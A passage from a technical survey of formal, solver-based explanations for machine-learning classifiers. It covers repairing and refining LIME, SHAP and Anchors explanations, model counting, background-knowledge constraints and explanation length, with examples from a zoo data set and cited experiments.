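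For the pit viper, Anchors returned a rule about hair, milk, "toothed" and fins. Eight of the features outside the rule appear in no tree and are dropped immediately. The table shows what happens to the other nine features. Within each group, they are in the data set's column order.

| Feature tested | What the solver finds if it can vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| feathers | a bird | stays |
| backbone | an invertebrate | stays |
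| venomous | no counterexample, because the tail is enough | goes |
| six legs | a bug | stays |
| tail | an amphibian with neither tail nor venom | stays |
| hair | no counterexample | goes |
| milk | a mammal | stays |
| toothed | no counterexample | goes |
| fins | a fish | stays |

XPlainer keeps two of the rule's four features and adds four new ones. If it had tested the tail before venom, it would have dropped the tail, because venom was still in the set. It would then have had to keep venom, which would have produced the viper's other minimal sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues report the set with the tail, so XPlainer must have tested venom first.

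In this example the special order did not affect the result. Milk and fins can each change the prediction on their own, so the program keeps them in any order, and the Anchors rule includes neither tail nor venom. If the rule had included venom, the program would have tested the tail earlier and returned the set with venom.

This order does not guarantee that much of the heuristic explanation will survive. In the earlier loan example, the bank grants a loan for collateral, or for a job together with a clean record, and the applicant has all three. If a heuristic tool explains the loan by the job alone, the program has to test collateral and record before the job. If it tests collateral first, it drops collateral and keeps the job and the record, which adds one feature to the original explanation. If it tests the record first, it drops the record, has to keep collateral, and then drops the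 job because collateral is sufficient. The repaired explanation is then collateral alone, which shares no feature with the original.

### Refining a pessimistic explanation

An explanation that has passed the test is a sufficient set, so deletion can start from it instead of the full instance. Shortening an explanation with five features then takes at most five calls to the solver, however many features the model has. The result is always a subset of the original explanation. If a tool explained the loan by collateral and job, refinement would drop the job.

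Refinement also searches only the features in the explanation it starts from. An explanation by job and record is already minimal, so refinement returns it unchanged, even though collateral alone would be a shorter explanation. XPlainer can also look for the smallest sufficient set within a given explanation, but this set may still be larger than the smallest one for the instance.

### Fewest changes and fewest features

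In the loan example, the better repair changed one feature and the worse one changed two. Ignatiev and colleagues do not guarantee the repair with the fewest changes, because finding it appears to be a harder kind of problem.

A solver can answer questions such as "Does this explanation have a counterexample?" A positive answer is easy to verify by running the model on the counterexample, and questions with this property form the class NP. A positive answer to "Is there a sufficient set that differs from this explanation in at most three features?" is harder to verify, because checking a proposed set means ruling out every possible counterexample. This question has the form "there is a set such that, for all inputs, …", and questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists believe that some of them are harder than anything in NP. Deletion avoids this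 difficulty because it needs only one solver call per feature, but the minimal set it finds depends on the order in which it tries the features and may not be the one closest to the original explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues call an efficient method for finding closest repairs unlikely, but not impossible, because their evidence is hardness results for related diagnosis problems. Finding a smallest sufficient set is also hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

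XPlainer finds smallest sufficient sets using hitting sets. It keeps an initially empty list of contrastive explanations. In each round, it computes a smallest set of features that hits every explanation on the list and tests whether this candidate is sufficient. If it is, no smaller sufficient set exists, because every sufficient set must hit the whole list. If the solver returns a counterexample, the features on which it differs from the instance include a contrastive explanation that the candidate does not hit. The program adds this explanation to the list and starts the next round.

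For the pit viper, the first candidate is the empty set. Each failure adds one of the six contrastive explanations, and the seventh candidate, which has six features, passes. In a larger model the number of rounds can grow exponentially, and Wu and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation for large neural networks.

Linear models are an exception. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, studied naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent of one another within each class. After taking logarithms, the model's decision depends on a sum with one term per feature. Let Γ be the margin by which the sum favours the predicted class, and let δⱼ be the most that the margin can lose if feature j changes. A set X is sufficient exactly when the features outside it cannot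 use up the margin:

Σ δⱼ < Γ, summed over all j outside X.

To find a smallest sufficient set, the program keeps features in order of decreasing δ until the rest satisfy this inequality. Sorting the features takes most of the computation.

In their example, the model guesses from four radio stations whether a listener is young. For a listener who likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, it predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56. Changing the answers for the four stations could reduce that margin by up to 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively. The third and fourth together can reduce it by at most 2.49, which is less than 2.56, so the answers for the first two are sufficient for the prediction. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) studies linear models that may decline to classify an input, and proves that a similar method finds a smallest sufficient set of features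 whenever the model does classify the input.

### What repair and refinement cost

Ignatiev and colleagues timed every step on the boosted trees of their 2019 experiment. The table gives average seconds per instance.

| Step | adult | lending | recidivism | compas | german |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by LIME | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Explanation by Anchors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
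| Check | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Repair to a minimal set | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 8.26 |
| Refinement to a minimal set | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.89 |
| Smallest set, after a failed check | 1.58 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 63.02 |
| Smallest set within a correct explanation | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 7.14 |

On four of the data sets, repair to a minimal set took less time than producing an explanation with LIME, and finding a smallest set took between 1.6 and about 4 times as long as finding a minimal one. Repair was much slower on *German*, which has the most features. It took 8.26 seconds, about 21 times as long as Anchors, and finding a smallest set took more than a minute.

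Refinement was usually faster than repair, as one would expect given that it starts from a smaller set, but it was slightly slower on *recidivism*. The two average times come from different instances, since XPlainer repairs explanations that fail the check and refines those that pass, and very few passed on *recidivism*.

Ignatiev and colleagues expected the hardness of the problem to limit XPlainer to small and medium-sized models.

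### Whose explanation is it?

The solver alone guarantees that a repaired explanation is correct. The heuristic affects only the order of the tests, and any order leads to a minimal sufficient set. The model and the instance determine which sets qualify. If there is only one, repair returns it even if the heuristic explanation consisted entirely of irrelevant features. It is therefore more accurate to call the result a formal explanation that used the heuristic one as a starting point. However, Ignatiev and colleagues state in a footnote that when XPlainer looks for a smallest set after a failed check, it computes the set from scratch.

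A refined explanation is easier to credit to the heuristic than a repaired one, because every feature in it comes from the original explanation. But few anchors needed refinement, and most of LIME's failures were also optimistic rather than pessimistic. A success rate after repair is therefore very weak evidence about LIME or Anchors.

The seed still affects which explanation a user sees when an instance has many minimal sufficient sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed these sets for 94,174 instances of naive Bayes models, stopping at a million per instance, and found about 29,200 per instance on average. All of them are correct, so the choice among them has to depend on something else. A heuristic that tends to pick influential features is a reasonable way to choose, and even a poor heuristic can't make the explanation incorrect.

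### Using heuristic scores to guide the search

Repair uses a heuristic only to divide the features into two groups. A method that scores each feature can determine the whole order in which the program tests them. If the program tests the lowest-scoring features first, it can drop many weak features while the strong ones keep the prediction unchanged. In a linear model, testing in ascending order of δ always leads to a smallest set. Other models offer no such guarantee, but the gains can be large.

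*Explaining, Fast and Slow* measured them on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The tests allowed each free pixel to change only slightly, as is usual for networks of this size.

| Order of testing | Average pixels in the explanation | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| plain order of the pixels | 231 | 98 |
| by Shapley values, as in SHAP | 176 | 93 |
| by sensitivity | 153 | 90 |

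A pixel's sensitivity measures how much the output changes when that pixel changes. Ordering by Shapley values made the explanations 24% shorter than the plain order did, and ordering by sensitivity made them 34% shorter. The sizes varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 136 to 161 pixels, so the averages are a poor guide to any single image. SHAP's top features often fail as explanations on their own, but its scores were still useful here for ordering pixels.

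Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved the sensitivity scores. The earlier VeriX method set a pixel to zero or inverted it and recorded the effect on the network's confidence. But the solver's test allows only small changes, so the new method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's output when one pixel varies within the permitted range. Changing a pixel with a high bound can do little to lower that output, so the program tests those pixels first.

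They also reduced the number of solver calls by using a binary search that tests a batch of consecutive features at once. If the whole batch can be removed, one call replaces many. Otherwise, the program splits the batch in half and tries again. The result is the same as testing the features one at a time in the same order. The method wastes calls when nearly every feature has to stay, because most batches fail, but images usually contain many pixels that can be removed. An alternative, QuickXplain, tries both halves before splitting either, which takes longer but can lead to a smaller set of features. The table shows the averages for a convolutional network, a common type for images, that recognises traffic signs.

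| Order | Search | Pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier sensitivity | one pixel at a time | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
| earlier sensitivity | binary search | 569.0 | 394.0 |
| earlier sensitivity | QuickXplain | 506.0 | 466.4 |
| guaranteed bounds | binary search | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| guaranteed bounds | QuickXplain | 355.3 | 330.1 |

The program also checks the most likely rival classes first, since they are the most likely to yield a counterexample, and this accounts for part of the time saved. The better order shortened the explanations by more than a third and also saved time. On handwritten digits, however, the same change reduced the average explanation for a convolutional network only from 105.7 to 100.8 pixels. Wu and colleagues suspect that the earlier explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

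*FAME* points out that this approach is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to provide that. If the scores are wrong, the program takes longer and returns a longer set, but the set is still sufficient and minimal as long as the solver answers every query. In the 2024 program, a pixel also stays when the solver stops without an answer, so the explanation may then contain pixels it doesn't need.

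Contrastive explanations can also reduce the number of solver calls. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) first collects single features that can change the prediction. Every sufficient set must contain them, so deletion can skip their tests. If the program has also found a pair that can change the prediction together, it must keep at least one of the two, so after dropping one it can keep the other without a test. For the pit viper, five features would need no test, and once the program had dropped venom, it could keep the tail without calling the solver.

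Heuristics can also guide the solver's internal search, which works largely by guessing values and following their consequences. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds a constraint of the form g → γ, where γ is a promising guess about the network and g is a new variable. The solver first tries g = true, which imposes γ. If it finds no solution that way, it can set g to false, and the constraint has no effect. The guess therefore can't change the answer, but it sped up the computation of explanations by orders of magnitude.

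By 2026, heuristic ordering had become a standard baseline. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) compares its method with deleting features in a fixed order and with deleting the least sensitive features first.

### Do heuristics pick the features that matter?

A heuristic can guide the search well only if it tends to identify influential features. Marques-Silva and colleagues examined this for Anchors and SHAP on naive Bayes models, where a program can list all the minimal sufficient sets for many instances. They counted how often each feature occurs in these sets and used the most frequent features as a standard. For an anchor with three features, for example, they counted how many were among the three most frequent. For SHAP, they compared the five highest-scoring features with the five most frequent.

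On two data sets, *adult* and a collection of e-mails called *Spambase*, Anchors and SHAP usually picked many of the frequent features, but in more than 2,000 instances the anchor contained none of them. Both heuristics were also slower than the exact program, which needed a few dozen microseconds to find a single minimal sufficient set. Anchors averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP averaged 99.58 seconds. This speed advantage is specific to linear models, and Marques-Silva and colleagues concede that a linear approximation like SHAP is of little interest for such models.

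Their standard, which they describe as a heuristic measure, differs from sufficiency. A rule made of frequent features can still have a counterexample, and a rule with no counterexample can be made of rare features. Suppose a bank gives four points for collateral, three for a job and one for each of three minor merits, and grants a loan from four points upwards. An applicant with all five has four minimal sufficient sets: collateral alone, and the job with any one of the minor merits. The job occurs in three of these sets, but collateral occurs in only one because it is sufficient on its own. An anchor that named only collateral would be correct and as short as possible, yet it would score zero.

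So the 2,000 anchors without a frequent feature are not necessarily wrong, though Marques-Silva and colleagues reasonably call them less trustworthy. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) later used the same count to score each feature by the share of an instance's minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In one of its examples, LIME and SHAP both give weight to a person's family relationship, which occurs in none of the sets, and fail to show that education has the highest share.

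## Which inputs count, and how often an explanation fails

A repaired explanation guarantees the prediction for every input in the input space, including inputs that can never occur. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to meet a weaker standard, finding rules that are right at least 95% of the time on altered versions of real data. The solver rejects such a rule as soon as it finds one exception, even if the exception is impossible, such as a husband who has never married. How much a failed test matters depends on which inputs ought to count and how many of them are exceptions.

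### Should impossible inputs count?

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced the solver test in 2019 and later co-wrote a criticism of it. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) argues that the solver has to consider combinations of values that never appear in practice, which makes sufficient sets longer than necessary. In census data, for example, every husband is married, but if the solver may combine "husband" with "never married", an explanation may have to list both relationship and marital status.

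Impossible inputs affect contrastive explanations more. The solver may find that changing marital status alone would reverse a prediction, but no real person could make that change and still be recorded as a husband. The model's output on such inputs is also less trustworthy because the training data contains no examples of them. An exception among them may reflect a quirk of the fitted formula rather than how the model treats people.

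Yu and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as features being independent and uniformly distributed. Sufficiency needs a weaker assumption. Its definition contains no probabilities, so a proof requires only that we treat every combination of feature values as possible.

There are still good reasons to keep the whole input space. A deployed model processes any row it receives, including rows with typing errors and rows designed to deceive it. The population may also change after training. A proof over all inputs covers these cases without first requiring agreement on a distribution. It is also hard to know which inputs are impossible, since a combination of values missing from 10,000 rows may only be rare.

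A set of features that passes the test over the whole input space is also right for all realistic inputs, whichever those are. A failure is less conclusive because the counterexample may never occur in practice, so it makes sense to check how common the exceptions are and whether any of them are realistic.

### Counting the exceptions

A single solver call can show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured this for Anchors. As before, let M be the constraints for the model, E the rule and π the constraints for the prediction. Let φ describe the permitted inputs, and let #(F) be the number of inputs that satisfy a formula F. Then

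precision = #(E ∧ M ∧ φ ∧ π) / #(E ∧ M ∧ φ).

The denominator counts the permitted inputs that match the rule, and the numerator counts those that also receive the same prediction. The rule is a sufficient set exactly when the ratio is 1. Every permitted input counts equally, so the ratio is the precision under a uniform distribution. The technique is called *model counting* because logicians call a solution of a formula a "model".

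Counting solutions is much harder than finding one. A program that could count them quickly could also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the search for a smallest sufficient set. Narodytska and colleagues therefore used ApproxMC3, which estimates the count with random hash functions. It adds parity constraints, each of which takes a random set of variables and requires an odd (or even) number of them to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough remain, the solver lists them, and the program doubles their number once per constraint. If ten constraints leave 40 solutions, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰, or 40,960.

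The estimate C comes with a guarantee,

P( #F / (1 + ε) ≤ C ≤ (1 + ε) · #F ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the tolerance and δ the risk of exceeding it. Narodytska and colleagues kept the default values, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with a probability of at least 80%. The guarantee for the precision is weaker, because the precision is a ratio of two counts. Both counts are within their limits with a probability of at least 60%, and even then the ratio can be wrong by a factor of 1.8², or 3.24. On that basis nobody could reliably tell a precision of 0.3 from one of 0.9. In practice the program is far more accurate. Narodytska and colleagues cite earlier tests with an observed error of 0.037 instead of 0.8, and their own preliminary trials with ratios gave similar results. The figures below thus depend on the program's record more than on its guarantee.

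The experiment used *binarized neural networks*, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1. Each neuron adds up whole numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. If the threshold is 2.3, for example, the neuron responds exactly when the sum is at least 3, so rounding the threshold up to 3 doesn't change when it responds. The neuron therefore responds when at least a certain number of its inputs have the right sign, and this condition can be translated exactly into logic. The networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for *recidivism* had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses.

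Narodytska and colleagues generated anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three data sets. Anchors estimated the precision of its rules at just over 0.99 on average. The table shows the average difference between this estimate and the counted precision. An input is "near the instance" if it matches the rule and differs from the instance in at most half of the remaining features.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Difference over all matching inputs | Difference near the instance |
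|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| adult | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On *adult*, a rule that Anchors rates at 0.99 is right for only about 65% of all matching inputs. Both figures can be correct, because they are based on different input distributions. Anchors draws whole rows from real data and overwrites only the features in the rule, whereas the counter gives equal weight to every combination of feature values. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high on some data sets, but the difference in distributions fits the numbers better. Sampling itself is unlikely to be at fault, since they note that ordinary random sampling would measure the precision efficiently if the inputs were unrestricted.

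Counting becomes necessary once there are further restrictions, such as a limit on the distance from the instance, because a sampler would have to throw away every draw that broke them, which could be nearly all draws. The restricted results also need careful interpretation because this neighbourhood is wide. With ten yes-or-no features outside the rule, it contains 638 inputs, and 462 of them differ from the instance in four or five of the ten, so the restricted count mostly describes inputs at the edge of the neighbourhood.

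Counting also shows that nearly every rule can have exceptions even when the rules are right for most matching inputs. In the earlier results on *recidivism*, 99.4% of the anchors for boosted trees had a counterexample, but the anchors for the binarized network were right for about 74% of matching inputs. These figures come from different models, so they do not describe the same rules.

### The precision of the pit viper's rule

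If all 32 matching patterns are equally likely, the precision of the Anchors rule for the pit viper is the chance that a matching animal has no feathers, does not have six legs, has a backbone, and has a tail or venom or both:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/32, or 9.4%.

Giving "six legs" a probability of one half is generous to insects. According to R Documentation's *Zoo Data*, the feature for legs takes six values in the original data: 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If each of them counts as a separate input, "six legs" is true one time in six, and the precision becomes

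1/2 × 5/6 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/32, or 15.6%.

With the same model and the same rule, the result rose by two thirds because of how the number of legs is recorded. Even a uniform distribution depends on how the data set divides a feature into values.

Many of the inputs in both counts are absurd, such as six-legged animals with feathers, but the rule would still fail if they were removed. Ignatiev and colleagues use the toad, a real animal, to refute the version of the rule in which the condition on teeth is "not toothed". The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 20 birds in the same data set, and all of them match this version because they have no hair, milk, fins or teeth. The model classifies all 20 as birds because they have feathers, so at least 21 of the 101 animals in the data are exceptions.

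### Background knowledge as extra constraints

Where impossible inputs are the problem, the remedy is to tell the solver about them. *Background knowledge* is a set of constraints φ that rule out combinations which cannot occur. The test for a counterexample then becomes

E ∧ M ∧ φ ∧ ¬π,

so that a solution has to be a permitted input. A set X is sufficient under φ if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) ∧ φ(x) → κ(x) = κ(v).

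The algorithms for deletion, repair and refinement work as before, with φ added to every solver call. Yu and colleagues prove that the hitting-set relation between sufficient sets and contrastive explanations still holds, provided that the instance obeys φ. If the instance violated φ, no permitted input would match all its values, and the full set of features would pass the sufficiency test for that reason alone.

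The pit viper example shows the effect of two facts from zoology: no animal with a backbone has six legs, and every animal with feathers has a backbone. They rule out 16 of the 32 patterns that match the Anchors rule but none of the three reptile patterns, so the precision under equal weights doubles to 3/16, or about 19%. However, the toad's pattern also remains. The viper's minimal sufficient sets shrink from six features to five, because each included "not six legs", which now follows from having a backbone.

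#### Learning the constraints from data

Few data sets come with a list of impossible combinations, so Yu and colleagues extract one automatically. Their program removes the class column and then treats each value of each feature as the class to predict. For the value "married", it looks for the shortest if-then rules that predict "married" without exception in the training data. One such rule is "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". An optimiser finds these rules one at a time, and the program blocks each rule after finding it, along with any logically equivalent rule. For example, it keeps only one of "if married and male, then husband" and "if male and not a husband, then not married".

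Yu and colleagues applied this to 24 public data sets. They divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions. The program, limited to rules of five conditions or fewer (counting the conclusion), found an average of 1,964 rules per version. In cross-validation, the average rule held for more than 99% of unseen rows.

If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of new rows, a new row breaks 20 rules on average. These failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but the guarantee doesn't cover a row that breaks even one rule. Yu and colleagues recommend checking the rules against separate data and discarding the inaccurate ones.

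#### What the constraints change

Yu and colleagues then measured how many heuristic explanations were sufficient, with and without the extracted rules. They tested decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks. The table gives the average percentage of sufficient explanations.

| Explainer | Knowledge | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
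|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | without | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | with | 31.1% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | without | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| SHAP | with | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | without | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Anchors | with | 73.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

Extra constraints can only remove counterexamples, so the share of correct explanations could only rise, and the important result is how much it rose. For Anchors on binarized networks, the share of correct anchors went from about one in fifteen to seven in ten. Most of the anchors that failed over the whole input space failed only on combinations that the extracted rules exclude. This supports the objection to the 2019 test, and Yu and colleagues consider the results with background knowledge more trustworthy, assuming that the knowledge is valid. But between 26% and 30% of the anchors still had a counterexample that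 satisfied all the extracted rules.

SHAP scored high partly because its explanations were long. For this test, Yu and colleagues kept all the features that SHAP or LIME scored in favour of the prediction, and a longer list of features leaves fewer inputs on which the explanation can fail. When they used the solver to shorten the correct explanations, they found that the great majority contained unnecessary features, often many.

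The constraints also changed the formal explanations. The next table shows the average size of the smallest explanation for four of the data sets, without and with background knowledge.

| Data set | Model | Sufficient set | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| adult | boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| adult | binarized network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
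| compas | decision list | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 |
| compas | boosted trees | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| compas | binarized network | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
| lending | decision list | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| lending | boosted trees | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| lending | binarized network | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |
| recidivism | decision list | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 |
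| recidivism | boosted trees | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 |
| recidivism | binarized network | 7.01 → 4.01 | 1.42 → 1.82 |

Sufficient sets became shorter everywhere, and in the most extreme case a smallest set shrank from 17 features to two. Contrastive explanations became longer. Without constraints, changing a single feature was nearly always enough to reverse a prediction, but the changed features often described a person who could not exist.

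One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows both effects. A decision list predicts a low income for a man whose status is "separated" and whose relationship is "not in family". Changing the status to "married" reverses the prediction. Under the constraint that every man outside a family is separated, the status cannot change alone, so the contrastive explanation must also include the relationship. The sufficient set no longer needs the status, because the man's sex and relationship imply it. The constraint holds in the paper's illustrative table of six people, which includes only one man outside a family. It is false in general, since such a man may never have married. A rule that has no exceptions in a small sample can therefore exclude changes that are possible in reality.

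Constraints can also change what an explanation is about. In another of their examples, recast here as a vote, a committee of three approves a proposal if at least two members vote yes. Members A and B vote yes, and C votes no. Without background knowledge, the only minimal sufficient set is the votes of A and B. Now suppose there is a known constraint that A and B both vote yes whenever C votes no. Then C's vote alone is a minimal sufficient set, so a vote against the proposal explains its approval. This explanation is correct under the constraint, but it depends more on the constraint than on the committee's voting rule.

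It is therefore useful to see which rules an explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues' program finds them by removing one background rule at a time and checking whether the explanation is still sufficient under the others. It shows the user the explanation along with the rules it could not remove, and a user who doubts one of those rules can reject the explanation too.

### A ball around the instance, or only a sample

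Another way to leave out remote inputs is to check only those within a fixed distance of the instance, as formal tools for neural networks commonly do. The proof then covers only this "ball" around the instance, so it doesn't apply even to realistic inputs outside it.

If only one feature of the pit viper may change at a time, removing either the tail or the venom alone does not alter the prediction, so neither feature is needed in the explanation. The other five tested features (no feathers, no milk, no fins, a backbone, not six legs) then form a minimal sufficient set. The toad has the same five values, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The proof is valid within the ball of single-feature changes, but a reader who applies the explanation to other animals will mispredict the model's output for the toad.

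The toad counts as a counterexample again if the ball is large enough. By the feature values that Ignatiev and colleagues list, it differs from the pit viper in four of the twelve features outside the Anchors rule: it is not a predator, has no venom, has four legs and has no tail. Narodytska and colleagues' neighbourhood would allow six differences, so it would include the toad. Even a small ball can contain impossible inputs, because a pit viper with feathers is only one change away from a real one.

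A stricter way to avoid impossible inputs is to consider only those in a given sample. Létoffé and colleagues call the results *rigorous model-agnostic explanations*. A sufficient set is defined as before, except that "for all inputs in F" becomes "for all inputs in the sample". The sample can be the training data, or the altered inputs that LIME, SHAP or Anchors generated. A program can check an explanation without a solver by searching the rows for one that matches the explanation but has a different prediction. This takes polynomial time and works for any model that can be queried.

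Such an explanation is stricter than an anchor, which may have exceptions even in its own sample. But the guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, so an input left out of the sample, even by chance, can be a counterexample.

Rare values are also a problem, because a set that matches no row except the instance itself passes automatically. The animal data include each animal's name, and only one row has the name "pitviper". If the name counts as a feature, it is a minimal sufficient set over the data, although no tree in the model tests it. The same can happen with an exact income or a date of birth. Dividing numbers into intervals helps because more rows then share a value. A larger sample also helps.

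An explanation can use real examples and still come with a proof about other inputs. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, still require an explanation to be sufficient over all feasible inputs. They describe feasibility with a *domain theory*, a formula that records how the model's conditions depend on each other. For example, "S > 30" cannot be true while "S > 20" is false. The user also supplies reference cases whose correct class is known, and an explanation must match at least k cases of the predicted class and none of the other class.

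This second requirement can exclude explanations that are true of the model. In an example by Audemard and colleagues, the model classifies an input as positive, and the input has three minimal sufficient sets. One also matches a case that the user knows is negative. That set is still sufficient, because the model wrongly classifies that case as positive too, but a user would have reason to find it unconvincing. The other two sets match one and two positive reference cases respectively, so the one that matches two is the best explanation by this standard.

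Such an explanation always exists for k = 0, because the full instance qualifies, but may not exist for larger k. Deciding whether one exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for random forests.

### Heuristics also depend on unrealistic inputs

The objection about impossible inputs also applies to heuristic methods such as LIME and SHAP, because both generate artificial inputs and learn from the model's outputs on them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) altered rows of the COMPAS data as LIME does and plotted them with the real rows, and the two groups fell in clearly different places. A program can therefore learn to tell real inputs from those generated by an explanation tool.

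Slack and colleagues used this to hide a discriminatory model. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased classifier f and has to give a regulator query access to it. The company builds a second classifier ψ that looks harmless, and combines the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To build the detector, they altered every row of the training data, labelled the altered rows as artificial, and trained a random forest of 100 trees to tell them from the originals. For LIME they added random noise to the features, and for SHAP they replaced some values with values from typical rows. The combined classifier gives the same predictions as f for real people, but for the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP generates, it mostly returns ψ's prediction.

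They tried this on three data sets: 6,172 criminal defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 communities with crime statistics, and 1,000 German credit applicants. The biased classifier used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The harmless classifier used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race in the first two, and loan payments relative to income in the third. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test instance. They ran LIME without its default division of numbers into quartiles. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* (2025) proposed one.

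The attack exploits the difference between the inputs people care about and the inputs the tool examines. It is harder to carry out against an exact test. If only the race of a real defendant is changed and the detector still accepts the altered row as real, f makes the prediction, and the prediction changes. Race is then a contrastive explanation by itself, so every sufficient set must contain it, whatever ψ does on other inputs. The company could try to make the detector reject such rows, but a row that differs from a real one only in race will often resemble some other real person.

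However, a solver needs the model itself, and the regulator in this scenario can only send queries. The regulator can still check an explanation over a sample, but the result depends on where the sample comes from. If the regulator uses the inputs that LIME generated, most of the answers come from ψ, and the check is as misleading as LIME. If the regulator uses records of real defendants and the detector recognises them all as real, all defendants with the same recorded race get the same prediction. Race alone is then a minimal sufficient set over the sample, so the check exposes the discrimination.

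## What accuracy costs in length

Slack and colleagues' biased classifier used only race to make predictions about real defendants, so race alone explained those predictions. Few models are so simple, and a correct explanation usually lists more features than a heuristic one. Ignatiev and colleagues measured the difference on the boosted trees from their 2019 experiment. The table gives the average number of features per explanation.

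| Data set | Features in the data | Anchors | Minimal sufficient set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The anchors were short partly because they were wrong. On *german*, no prediction has a sufficient set with fewer than three features, so every anchor with one or two features had a counterexample. On *lending*, where 97% of the anchors were correct, they were almost as long as the sufficient sets. A few anchors were much too long. The longest on *german* listed all 21 features, while no minimal set XPlainer found had more than 15.

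Accuracy accounts for only part of the extra length. On *german*, minimal sets average 6.8 more features than anchors, while smallest sets average 4.1 more. The difference of 2.7 features comes from using the quick deletion algorithm instead of the slow search for a smallest set.

### The price of each feature

In the animal model, we can work out how much each extra feature adds to an explanation's precision. Suppose each of the seven features in the trees is independently true or false with equal probability. The table shows the highest precision a rule for the pit viper can reach with a given number of features.

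| Features in the rule | Best choice | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | no feathers, no milk, no fins, backbone, not six legs, and either tail or venom | 1 |
| 5 | the same without tail or venom | 0.75 |
| 4 | any four of those five | 0.375 |
| 3 | any three of them | 0.188 |
| 2 | any two of them | 0.094 |
| 1 | any one of them | 0.047 |
| 0 | nothing | 0.023 |

Dropping the sixth feature lowers the precision from 1 to 0.75, and dropping any further feature halves the remaining precision, because each of those five features can change the prediction by itself. A user who would accept a precision of 0.95 therefore still needs all six features.

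For the viper, Anchors returned a four-feature rule that is only as precise as the best two-feature rule. A rule with four well-chosen features would have been correct four times as often.

The best rule also depends on the distribution. If "six legs" is true only one time in six, the best five-feature rule omits the legs and keeps the tail. Its precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

The bear needs a much shorter explanation. With no features fixed, the model predicts "mammal" for exactly half of all inputs, and fixing only the milk feature raises the precision to 1. The number of features needed for an accurate explanation can therefore vary widely between two instances classified by the same model.

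### Allowing a few exceptions

A *probabilistic explanation* is a set X of features whose precision reaches a chosen threshold τ:

P(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) ≥ τ.

With τ = 1 and every input possible, this is a sufficient set. Researchers also use the names "δ-sufficient reason" and "δ-relevant set". Most research assumes that all inputs are equally likely and looks for a minimal or smallest set that reaches the threshold.

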